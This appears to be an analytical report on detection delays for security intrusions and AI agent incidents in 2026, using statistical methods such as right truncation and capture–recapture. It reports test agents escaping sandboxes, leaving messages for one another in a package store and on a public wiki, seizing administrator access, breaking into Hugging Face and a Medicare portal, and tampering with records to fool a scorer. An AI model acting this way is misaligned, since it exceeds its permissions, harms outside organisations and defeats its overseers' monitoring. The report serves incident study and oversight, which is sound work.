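Of the discovered intrusions in Mandiant's 2025 data, 61.6% were found within 30 days and 88.3% within six months. If one intrusion in five is never discovered, only 80% × 61.6% = 49% of all intrusions are found within 30 days, so the true median is more than a month rather than the reported 14 days. If 45% are never discovered, the true median is more than six months.

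### Slow incidents go missing from recent years

A list of recent incidents includes those that people found quickly but lacks many that will take longer to discover. Statisticians call this right truncation. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (2024) warns that ignoring it can lead researchers to underestimate the mean delay.

The guide also distinguishes truncation from right censoring. If a clinic follows infected patients who aren't yet ill, its data are right-censored, because it has a record of these patients and knows how long each has gone without falling ill. A register that lists only people who have fallen ill is truncated, because it omits everyone else who is infected. Dwell times are truncated in the same way, because they are recorded only for intrusions that have been detected.

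Suppose that 1,000 fast-found incidents and 1,000 slow-found ones begin evenly over one year. The mean delay is 10 days for the fast kind and 400 days for the slow kind. The delays are exponential, which means that the chance of discovery on any day is the same however long the incident has already lasted. An incident that begins in January has most of the year in which to come to light, while one that begins on 30 December has a day or two. Averaged over all start dates, the share found by the end of the year is

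1 − (m/T)(1 − e^(−T/m)),

where *m* is the mean delay, *T* is the length of the period in the same units, and *e* is the constant 2.718. For the fast kind, with *m* = 10 and *T* = 365, the share is 97%. For the slow kind, with *m* = 400, it is only 34%.

| | Fast kind | Slow kind | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents that began | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Known by the end of the year | 973 | 344 | 1,317 |
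| Share of known incidents | 74% | 26% | 100% |
| True mean delay, days | 10 | 400 | 205 |
| Mean delay of known incidents, days | 10 | 104 | 34 |

The slow kind makes up half of all incidents but only about 26% of the known ones. The known slow incidents are also the ones detected soonest, so their mean delay appears to be 104 days instead of 400. The mean delay across all known incidents is 34 days, a sixth of the true mean.

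This problem affects Mandiant's annual figures less, because the firm groups cases by when it investigated them. A 400-day intrusion that began in 2024 can still appear in the data for 2025. If the number of intrusions were the same every year, slow cases from earlier years would offset this year's slow cases that are still undiscovered. When intrusions are increasing, earlier years supply too few slow cases to do this. If both kinds of incident in the example doubled every year, the slow kind would be about 37% of each year's discoveries, however long the firm had been collecting data. *Hospital length of stay for COVID-19 patients* describes the same effect early in an outbreak, when most patients were admitted recently and only the short stays have ended.

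Truncation is a much bigger problem for AI agents, whose incident record is short. A list of agent incidents compiled in June 2026 would have left out Anthropic's January case, because the company didn't come across it until August.

### Whose incidents get counted

Mandiant's figures describe organisations that hired Mandiant, which could bias them in either direction. The firm rarely sees an intrusion that a company's own staff removed within an hour, so its typical case may have taken longer to detect than most. It also rarely sees organisations that can't afford an investigation, some of which may take far longer to notice an intrusion.

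Public lists of agent incidents have a similar problem. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed failures, takes its largest block of records from a single research site. Vendors with well-developed disclosure programmes are more visible in it, and the paper cautions that its counts can't show how common incidents are. Recorded delays in noticing incidents will be skewed too. A developer that searches its old transcripts and publishes what it finds will add long delays to the record, so it may appear slower than a less careful developer that never looks and therefore adds none.

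### When the logs run out

Many BRICKSTORM intrusions lasted longer than the 90 days for which victims kept logs. When the record of an intrusion's start is lost, the intrusion looks shorter than it was. Kutscher adds that the network appliances involved have little storage, which leaves investigators few other traces. Some intruders also clear logs or disguise when they changed a file.

Suppose investigators eventually discovered every slow incident in the example above but had only 90 days of logs for each. They would record every longer incident as lasting 90 days, and the recorded mean for slow incidents would be 81 days instead of 400.

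Lost logs would hardly change Mandiant's overall median of 14 days, because a 393-day intrusion recorded as 90 days is still in the longer half of the cases. They mainly distort the mean and the figures for long intrusions. Investigators can sometimes date an intrusion from other evidence, such as old backups. They must have done so, or had longer logs, in at least half of Mandiant's espionage cases, because the median for those is 122 days.

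Poor records can also make a delay look longer. Sangari and Dallal (2022), in *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents*, found large spikes of incidents dated 1 January. They assumed this date was a default for incidents where only the year was known. An incident that began in November would then appear to have started ten months early.

Losing the record matters more for agents than for intruders. An intruder who is still in the network keeps leaving new traces, but a quiet agent run that ended months ago may have left only its transcript.

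### The cases behind a median

Even with complete data, the median is a poor measure of the slowest cases. If investigators eventually discovered all 2,000 incidents in the example, the median delay would be 27 days and the mean 205 days. If the slow kind took ten times as long to discover, with a mean of 4,000 days, the overall mean would rise to 2,005 days but the median only to 45.

A high percentile would show the change. One incident in ten lasts more than 644 days in the original example and more than 17 years in the slower version. Security firms could easily publish a high percentile alongside the median, but truncation and lost logs would distort it most.

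### Looking back for the start of an attack

In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) measured delay without relying on victims' reports. They studied zero-day attacks, which exploit a software flaw before it is publicly disclosed. The antivirus firm Symantec had records of programs downloaded on 11 million computers, including malicious programs that nobody recognised at the time. Bilge and Dumitras took files later found to exploit known flaws and searched the records for each file's first appearance. If a file appeared before the flaw was disclosed, they had found a zero-day attack and could estimate how long it had lasted.

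They identified 18 flaws that attackers had used in this way, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks lasted from 19 days to 30 months, with a median of 8 months and a mean of 312 days. These figures measure how long the whole security community missed an attack, so we should expect them to exceed the time a single victim takes to notice an intruder.

The biases are hard to avoid, even in this study. The download records begin in February 2008, and two of the 18 attacks, including the longest, first appear in that month. Both may have started earlier, and Bilge and Dumitras advise readers to treat their durations as lower bounds. Ten of the 18 attacks started in 2008, six in 2009, two in 2010 and none in 2011. Many attacks that started in 2010 and 2011 were probably still secret when the study's data ended, which is a more likely explanation for the decline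 than attackers losing interest.

The security researcher Dave Aitel (2016) objected in *You cannot use IDS data to talk about 0days or attacks* that data of this kind carry "massive observer bias". Aitel asked what the paper would have looked like if the most widely used zero-day had been in Symantec's own antivirus product. The objection is strong, and it means that the 18 may not be typical, but it doesn't undermine the finding that some attacks went unnoticed for many months.

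RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) used a rarer source, a private collection of zero-day exploits. The collection included flaws the public had never learned about, so its data were censored rather than truncated. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* reported that more than half of the flaws were still publicly unknown. RAND put the average life of an exploit and its underlying flaw at 6.9 years. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

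Leaving out unfinished cases can make the average time to discovery too low. For example, suppose two of five secret flaws become public after 1 and 3 years, while the other three are still secret after 6, 7 and 8 years. The average for the public ones is 2 years. But the five flaws have been secret for a combined 25 years, with two discoveries, so if the chance of discovery is constant, the best estimate of the mean is 25 ÷ 2 = 12.5 years.

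We can't attribute the whole gap between 312 days and 6.9 years to undiscovered cases. RAND measured how long flaws stayed secret rather than how long attacks using them did, and the owners of a private collection of exploits have good reason to use them sparingly. Still, the comparison shows that discovered cases can be a poor guide to what people have worked to keep secret.

### Correcting for incidents still to be found

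Epidemiologists encountered right truncation when they tried to measure how long AIDS takes to develop. As *On a simple estimation of the proportional odds model under right truncation* explains, studies of people infected through blood transfusions could identify only those who had developed AIDS before the study ended, so people with long incubation periods were missing. *Incubation period of AIDS in patients infected via blood transfusion* (Medley, Anderson and Cox, 1987) cites an earlier statistical estimate of 4.5 years for the mean and a rougher one of 15. Its own analysis gave 8.2 years for adults. *Incubation period of AIDS in San Francisco* (1989) reported a median of 9.8 years, using a different method and population.

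The correction can matter for short delays too. In data on 65 early COVID-19 patients, it raised the estimated mean incubation period from 3.5 days to 4.7, according to *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks*.

The correction uses old cases to estimate how many recent ones are still missing. The data in the hypothetical record below end in December 2025.

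| Year incident began | Found the same year | Found one year later | Found two years later | Known so far | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| 2024 | 80 | 60 | – | 140 | 200 |
| 2025 | 160 | – | – | 160 | 400 |

Counts of known incidents leave out those nobody has found yet, which can make discovery look faster and growth look slower than they are. Of the 400 known incidents, people found 280, or 70%, in the year they began. Only the 2023 incidents have had time to show a two-year delay, and people had found 70 of those 100 by the end of 2024. If the 2024 incidents follow the same pattern, the 140 known ones are 70% of a total of 200. Across 2023 and 2024, people therefore found 120 of an estimated 300 incidents in the year they began, or 40%. At that rate, the 160 known incidents from 2025 imply a total of 400. On these estimates, incidents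 have doubled each year, and most go unnoticed past the year they began.

Sangari and Dallal applied a method of this kind, adapted from AIDS research, to a large database of American cyber incidents. The raw counts fell in recent years, but the corrected counts rose. They also estimated that organisations discover only 8–18% of incidents right away, while the rest cluster around a much longer delay. They measured the delay up to public reporting, so it includes any time a victim spent deciding whether to tell anyone.

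Avanzi, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency*, found the same reversal in breach notices from eight US states. The number of breaches appeared to fall after 2020, but it rose once they added breaches that companies had yet to report. Companies reported at least 80% of breaches within a year of the breach and 90% within a year and a half. The average delay for larger breaches in California grew from 2.8 quarters in early 2012 to 3.4 quarters in late 2021. Mandiant's median fell steeply over the same years. The two trends are compatible because the reporting delay also includes the time a company took to investigate and report.

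Avanzi and colleagues found that larger breaches took longer to report than smaller ones, while *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) found no apparent link between size and delay. Neither result suggests that the worst incidents come to light soonest.

The correction relies on delays staying stable, or at least changing in a way that researchers can model. Sangari and Dallal waited a year to test their corrections. Those to the 2017 data had predicted too few incidents for the more recent months, and those to the 2018 data had generally predicted too many. The method also can't estimate delays longer than the record. The table treats the 2023 total as complete, so the calculation leaves out any incident that takes four years to surface. With only a year or two of data on agent incidents, researchers can't use the correction to estimate how many take three years to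 find.

A simpler correction is to wait until more of the old incidents have been found, then count them again. In the earlier example, people have found 34% of the slow incidents after one year, 74% after two and 89% after three. Waiting requires few assumptions, but by the time the results for AI agents were available, operators would have replaced most of the models they described.

### Estimating what both searches missed

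Capture–recapture is a way to estimate how many intrusions have gone undetected, without waiting for them to be discovered. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) traces the method to 1896, when Petersen devised it to estimate how many fish were migrating into a Danish fjord. A biologist marks the fish in one catch, releases them, and counts how many turn up in a second catch. If few do, the population is probably large.

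The same reasoning works for any two searches. Suppose a transcript monitor finds 40 incidents of agent misbehaviour. A separate audit of server logs finds 30, including 12 that the monitor also found. The audit caught 12 of the monitor's 40 incidents, or 30%. If it catches 30% of all incidents, its 30 finds imply a total of 100:

estimated total = (found by first × found by second) ÷ found by both = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100.

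The two searches found 58 different incidents between them, so an estimated 42 remain unseen.

*Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) compares 18 flaws found by an automated search with 43 that Symantec's analysts had reported for the same years. About seven were on both lists, which gives an estimated total of 18 × 43 ÷ 7 ≈ 111, about twice the 54 on the two lists combined. Bilge and Dumitras didn't make this calculation, but they suggested that there may be more than twice as many zero-day attacks as people had thought. The estimate is fragile, since one more match would lower it to 97.

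It also assumes that the searches are independent, meaning a flaw on one list is no more or less likely to be on the other. The automated search couldn't detect attacks through web pages, for example, but the analysts could. Such differences reduce the overlap and may make the estimate too high. But both searches depended heavily on what one antivirus firm could see. If they missed the same attacks, the estimate is too low.

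Searches that miss the same incidents can be badly misleading. Suppose 50 incidents are easy to find and 200 are hard, and each search finds 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones.

| | Easy | Hard | All together |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 50 | 200 | 250 |
| Found by the first search | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Found by the second search | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Found by both | 32 | 2 | 34 |
| Estimated total | 50 | 200 | 106 |

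The formula gives the right answer for each kind separately, but only 106 for all incidents together, less than half the true number. Both searches tend to find the same easy incidents, and this large overlap makes it look as if few incidents remain to be found. Estimating each kind separately corrects the error only if both searches find at least some hard incidents. If neither can find any, the formula gives no estimate for the hard kind and an estimate of 50 for all incidents.

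For agents, capture–recapture would work poorly with a transcript monitor and a human reviewer who read the same transcripts, because both would miss any action missing from the transcripts. Using transcripts and server logs would work better, but investigators would still have to decide when two finds are the same incident. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) gives this difficulty and the lack of independence as reasons why capture–recapture fails for software flaws found by automated testing.

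Another option, described in *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020), is to insert flaws into software and measure how many the testers catch. An operator could do the same with staged misbehaviour, but the result would apply only to the kinds of misbehaviour someone thought to stage.

Outsiders can sometimes estimate an unseen total from a single record. In 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation wrote thousands of pages on a public wiki, many of them labelled with a date that the test had randomly assigned to the run. More runs would mean more shared dates. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (Lütje, 2026) used this pattern to estimate about 876 runs, with a 95% interval of 784 to 1,008. Other reconstructions ranged from 800 to 1,400.

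A developer may care less about how many incidents were missed than about whether new kinds of failure are still to come. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance of a new kind from the number of kinds seen exactly once. If 1,000 agent sessions contain 20 kinds of failure that occurred only once, the chance that the next session shows a new kind is about 2%. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed a version that lets a developer check the estimate after every session and stop testing once it is low enough. They tried it on records of real coding agents. Their basic method assumes that someone can reliably tell whether a session contains a failure. An extension allows a cheaper, imperfect judge, such as an AI model, but still needs correct labels for some sessions. If agents misbehave in a way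 that even the most careful reviewer would take for normal work, the estimated chance of a new failure can fall towards zero while that misbehaviour continues.

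## How long did OpenAI's agents run before the company understood what they were doing?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI connected the attack with its own agents on 20 July, nine days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. By then, 68 days had passed since agents inside OpenAI began exchanging unauthorised messages, and about 55 since OpenAI's staff first saw signs of it. For most of those 68 days, people at OpenAI had some of the evidence but didn't yet understand it.

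### From a stray note to a break-in

The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated computer environments that OpenAI built to control what they could reach. They still needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal store of software packages, which many of them shared. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the first file that agents are known to have written to the store dates from 20 April.

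On 12 May, during a training run, an agent needed a file it couldn't reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file, and left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents began to find such notes and leave their own, and the store became a message board. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login, so they could use the store without breaking into anything.

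By 26 May, agents had also gained internet access that they weren't supposed to have. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team saw both an agent using the message board and instances of the disallowed internet access. This is the earliest sighting that OpenAI reports.

A month later, agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. On 26 June, they gained administrator access to the package store. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alert about something probing machines across the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and worked out that agents were using the store as a message board and as a route to other systems. But the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

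The agents continued, and late on 4 July their heavy use of the store caused an outage. While investigating, responders found an unauthorised user account and other changes, which showed that someone had gained administrator control of the store. The responders took the store offline, brought up a rebuilt version, removed the shared login from new work, and reported the flaw to the software's developer.

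OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC that night, agents reached the internet again, and by the following afternoon they had started a new message board.

OpenAI's agents first ran commands on a Hugging Face server on 11 July. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

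On 19 July, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual activity connected with the package store. The cause was a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own cloud systems. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. The files they recovered included Hugging Face credentials, so on 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while dealing with the intrusion into its own systems, and had found the address of OpenAI's package store during its investigation. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

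### One incident, several delays

| From | To | Days | What the delay measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take over the package store, 26 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, 27 June | About 1 | How fast the network alarms worked |
| Agents take over the package store, 26 June | Responders discover the takeover, 5 July | 9 | How long one serious breach stayed hidden |
| The message board appears, 13 May | An internal team sees it, around 26 May | About 13 | Time to the first signal |
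| Agents first run code at Hugging Face, 11 July | OpenAI links the attack to its agents, 20 July | 9 | Time to attribute the attack |
| An internal team sees the board, around 26 May | OpenAI makes the link, 20 July | About 55 | Time from the first signal to full recognition |
| The message board appears, 13 May | OpenAI makes the link, 20 July | 68 | The whole delay |

The one-day figure is the most favorable to OpenAI, but it covers only the time until an alarm. OpenAI gives the date of the June alert but not the hour, so the gap was between about 4 and 28 hours. That alert was also for the probing of the network. Responders didn't discover the takeover of the store until the store failed, nine days after the takeover began. It came to light only because the agents overloaded the system they were using.

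OpenAI took nine days, from 11 to 20 July, to learn that its agents had attacked another company. It couldn't have read about the attack during the first five days because Hugging Face hadn't announced it yet. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents four days after the announcement.

The figure closest to a dwell time is 68 days. It covers a practice that spread among many agents in different training runs and tests, so it doesn't show how long any one agent ran. The starting date is also debatable. The count is 73 days from 8 May, when an agent tried and failed to use the store to reach the internet, and 91 days from the first stray file in April.

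The best endpoint is 19 July, when responders began stopping the tests, or 20 July, when OpenAI learned how far the agents had gone. One could also argue for 5 July, 53 days after the message board appeared, when responders recognised that agents had taken over the store. But OpenAI restarted the tests two days later, and it probably wouldn't have if the people in charge had understood what the agents were doing.

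68 days is almost five times Mandiant's median of 14 days for all intrusions, and a little over half its median of 122 days for espionage. A single case can't show how long agent misbehaviour typically goes unnoticed, and this one became famous because it ended in an attack on another company. Similar message boards that did no damage might still be undiscovered.

### How Hugging Face noticed

Hugging Face recognised the attack about a week before OpenAI did. It wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week" and that the attacker had moved through its systems over a weekend. It therefore probably recognised the attack on Monday 13 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the last agent action Hugging Face recovered was at 14:14 UTC that day, after its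 security team had cut network access.

The agents first ran commands on a Hugging Face server at 16:07 UTC on 11 July, so the delay was at most about 46 hours. skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes a slightly longer figure from Hugging Face, of roughly two and a half days inside its systems. This is consistent with counting from early on 11 July, when the agents first got one of Hugging Face's servers to disclose internal information.

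Hugging Face used an AI model to sort its security alerts, and the company noticed the intrusion when several of them fitted together. But there was a delay before it recognized the attack, too. Several of its security tools had reacted, as noze explains, but the alerts didn't get the priority they deserved. Afterwards, the company changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

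OpenAI's three alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, also came at weekends. OpenAI doesn't mention this as a cause, and it acted on the last alert within hours.

Hugging Face had a large advantage over OpenAI because the activity it saw had no innocent explanation. A stranger running commands on its servers was an intruder, whether human or machine. OpenAI had asked its agents to practise hacking, so the same kind of activity could look like part of their assigned work.

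Hugging Face couldn't tell whose agents they were. On 16 July, it still didn't know which model had powered the attack, and thought it could be either a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or a model that anyone can download. It had found traces of OpenAI's package store by 20 July, but the published accounts don't show when it found them or whether it understood what they were. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts and could have read what they were doing to Hugging Face. The two companies connected the attack to OpenAI's agents only by comparing their evidence.

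This makes it hard to credit the discovery to a single detection channel. By Mandiant's standard for intrusions, which counts the first evidence, the detection was internal, because OpenAI's own staff saw the message board in May. But Hugging Face recognised the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. OpenAI made the link after an internal alert about an attack on its own systems, which began after the one on Hugging Face had ended. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's cloud systems that day, OpenAI might not have found out until Hugging Face traced the attack back to it.

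Hugging Face's short delay also doesn't cover everything that agents did on its platform. On 26 May, OpenAI's agents created a repository and ran small applications there, using login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected with the July attack. To Hugging Face, it would probably have looked like ordinary activity by the account owners.

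Even two days was too long to contain the July attack, because within 13 hours the agents went from running code on one server to having administrator access across several groups of servers. OpenAI's best chance to prevent this came earlier. Its staff first saw the message board 46 days before the agents ran code at Hugging Face, and the June alert came 14 days before. OpenAI could have reacted slowly to either signal and still stopped the tests in time.

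### Why the signals did not become recognition

At OpenAI, responders had attributed the activity to ExploitGym by 27 June, but more than three weeks passed before the company recognised how serious it was. In the retailer example, recognition came before attribution.

Knowing that the activity came from its own test may even have delayed OpenAI's recognition of the threat. ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so an agent that probes a network can look harmless, as if it is only doing the test. In an ordinary intrusion, by contrast, finding out who is responsible usually makes the threat clearer.

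This explanation is an inference, because OpenAI hasn't published why the on-call staff let the test continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticises the company's report for leaving out employees' reasoning. That omission seriously limits what others can learn from the delay, because people made the most important decision in the case.

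According to OpenAI, when responders repaired the store in early July, the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about the message board or why it mattered. Yet a team had seen the board about six weeks earlier, and the responders to the June alert had described it little more than a week before the repair.

Without it, the outage would have looked like a flaw in one piece of software, and OpenAI largely treated it as one. The company closed the hole the agents had used, but the agents still had the same reason to look for another. Many had tasks that were probably impossible and unusually large budgets to keep trying. Some came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the first message board was in use, and these agents worked out a new way to leave messages soon after the tests resumed.

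Responsibility was also divided. OpenAI acknowledges that unexpected agent behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it may take several specialist teams. Its plans include specifying which teams must join a response and who may pause a test, which would have been useful in June. A security engineer looking for an outsider in the network might have found only the company's own agents and closed the case. The same evidence might have alarmed a researcher who studies how models cheat, but that researcher might never have seen the alert.

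The agents' transcripts could have shown how the signals were connected, but OpenAI's monitoring of agents' written reasoning had focused more on its internal coding agents than on research tests. OpenAI has since extended this monitoring and claims that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach.

Months before the Hugging Face incident, two employees reportedly emailed top executives because they worried that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests, according to a New York Times article quoted in Marcus (2026), *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees said that the company added no security measures. If this account is right, OpenAI knew that it might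 miss signals. But it doesn't explain why staff misjudged the signals they did receive, the May sighting and the June alert.

It is also easy to judge those staff unfairly, because the published timeline includes the alerts that turned out to matter but doesn't count similar alerts that led nowhere. Suppose ExploitGym had set off 50 network alerts in two months, and two of them came from agents that were escaping their sandboxes. A responder who stopped the test every time would have been wrong 48 times. But a needless pause delays some researchers' work by a day or two, while a missed escape can end in an attack on another company, so it can be right to stop a test even when the alert is probably false.

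OpenAI now seems to accept this reasoning. In June, the test went on unless someone found a reason to stop it, but under the company's new rules, responders should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm.

### What outside investigators found

OpenAI allowed three researchers to examine the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the second message board. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

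This was a small share of the agents in the tests, of which OpenAI had launched tens of thousands. But it was large enough for even a modest random check to find. If there were 40,000 agents in total, those on the board made up 3%, and a reviewer who opened 100 transcripts at random would have had a 95% chance of opening at least one of theirs:

1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 0.95.

The reviewer would probably have understood what was happening, because the agents described it openly in their reasoning. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", one wrote. Others recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but joined in anyway. Some agents also tampered on a small scale with the records of their own actions, to fool the test's automated scorer rather than people.

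But the check would have had to be frequent. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined the board and sent over a thousand messages. Wijk and colleagues found that during the main phase of the attack, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board quickly took part. A reviewer who sampled transcripts once a week could have found nothing on 7 July and hundreds of attackers on 14 July, after the attack had ended.

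A reviewer could also have improved on a random sample by first reading transcripts from long runs and from tasks that no model had solved, both of which an operator can easily record. In OpenAI's analysis, no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work.

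Reading the transcripts is still a lot of work. They were so long that the three researchers delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The transcripts were also missing a small fraction of the relevant activity. OpenAI first invited the researchers for two days, then invited them back twice, partly because their early reports had noted gaps in the data. They needed six days on site over more than two weeks to reconstruct less than a week of activity that they already knew to look for.

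The researchers' investigation can't settle how long OpenAI took to understand what its agents were doing, because OpenAI set the scope. It covered 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. It excluded the first message board's early weeks, the attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation of the incident. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published account, although the researchers state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

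The researchers took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they value at about $400,000. They also say they knew a harsh account might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. This influenced some of their decisions about wording and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

The outside evidence is strongest on what the agents did in the second week of July, because Hugging Face's records independently support the dates of the break-in. OpenAI is the only source for the sighting in May, the decision in June and the incomplete repair in July. These dates embarrass the company, which is a reason to believe them, but there may be earlier signals that OpenAI has not found or has chosen not to publish. Any such signal would make the gap between the first signal and recognition longer than 55 days.

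## How long did the other known agent incidents go unnoticed?

The known delays in the other agent incidents disclosed in 2026 range from about three days to more than six months, excluding the deletion of a database, which was hard to miss. Most of these incidents were found in searches that began after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, so the delays mostly measure how long it took for somebody to look.

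### Anthropic's search of old test runs

Anthropic began searching its old transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the search covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By the next day, the company had found three incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April, so 85 to 114 days passed before the company found it, depending on the exact date.

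The same search could have found the April break-ins in May. They were in the transcripts all along, but Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, believed the agents had no internet access, so neither had a reason to look for real victims. Anthropic acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped expose the problem sooner.

Random spot checks would probably have failed. The three incidents took up only six of the 141,006 runs, so a reviewer would have needed to open about 55,000 runs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them:

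1 − (1 − 55,000/141,006)^6 ≈ 0.95.

By contrast, 100 transcripts would probably have been enough to expose OpenAI's second message board.

Anthropic tried to tell the three victims on 27 July. By 30 July it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

PyPI, the public registry for Python software, did notice part of one incident. Its security systems removed a malicious package about an hour after a Claude model uploaded it. But PyPI could see only malware from a new account. Anthropic learned of the upload from its own transcripts and then told PyPI who was behind it. The removal didn't stop the agent, which was preparing another malicious package when its session timed out.

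Anthropic's first search also missed an incident, the January break-in, because the AI agent it relied on to find the relevant transcripts overlooked a batch. Staff found that batch in August while collecting transcripts for METR, which is investigating the incidents. By then, the break-in had gone unnoticed for six to eight months.

In that run, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained administrator access to an outside organisation's system and read one person's private information. It had tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the test prevented it. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the session ended only when the model used up its computing budget.

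Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

This is good evidence that Anthropic's records don't contain dozens of similar break-ins, but it can't rule out a few. A scan that misses one such incident in four would still find all four known ones about a third of the time (0.75^4 ≈ 0.32). Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the scan. The first stage could have missed an agent that misbehaved without using the internet, for example by cheating on a coding test.

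### The Medicare portal and OpenAI's wider review

On 19 June, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent turned to the portal after trying and failing to get unpublished data from another health agency. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent opened both public and non-public files. When the incident was announced, the Australian government believed the agent had not accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

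This is the best-dated incident after the Hugging Face attack, because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the sequence:

| Date | What happened | Days from start |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident after a retrospective review | 54 |
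| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a flaw | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident | 92 |
| 23 September | The incident becomes public | 96 |

OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to find the incident and at least another 29 days to report it. Both delays matter because OpenAI could stop its agent, but only Services Australia could repair the portal.

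The agency was also slow to process the warning. OpenAI sent it to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public and called the problem a "security vulnerability". Staff saw it almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the mailbox, and then had to establish whether the flaw was real.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the incident in a speech to the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the late disclosure. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the incident may also have affected three other government systems.

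The Medicare case came out of a much larger review, which OpenAI began after the Hugging Face attack. IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that the review covered roughly 50 petabytes of data and that OpenAI expected it to take months. By 26 September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

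OpenAI explained that some models had used their internet access in unintended ways, or had lacked restrictions that the company would now apply, so the notices don't mean that its agents broke into 100 organisations. It still considers the Hugging Face attack the most severe case it has found. But the number of notices suggests that the publicly dated incidents are only a small part of what the review has found.

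### Messages on a public wiki

OpenAI's agents also used DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki for programmers, to swap answers to a timed test. Anyone could read what they wrote. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, dates the first posts to 24 May. A moderator noticed them nine days later, on 2 June, and cleaned them up as spam.

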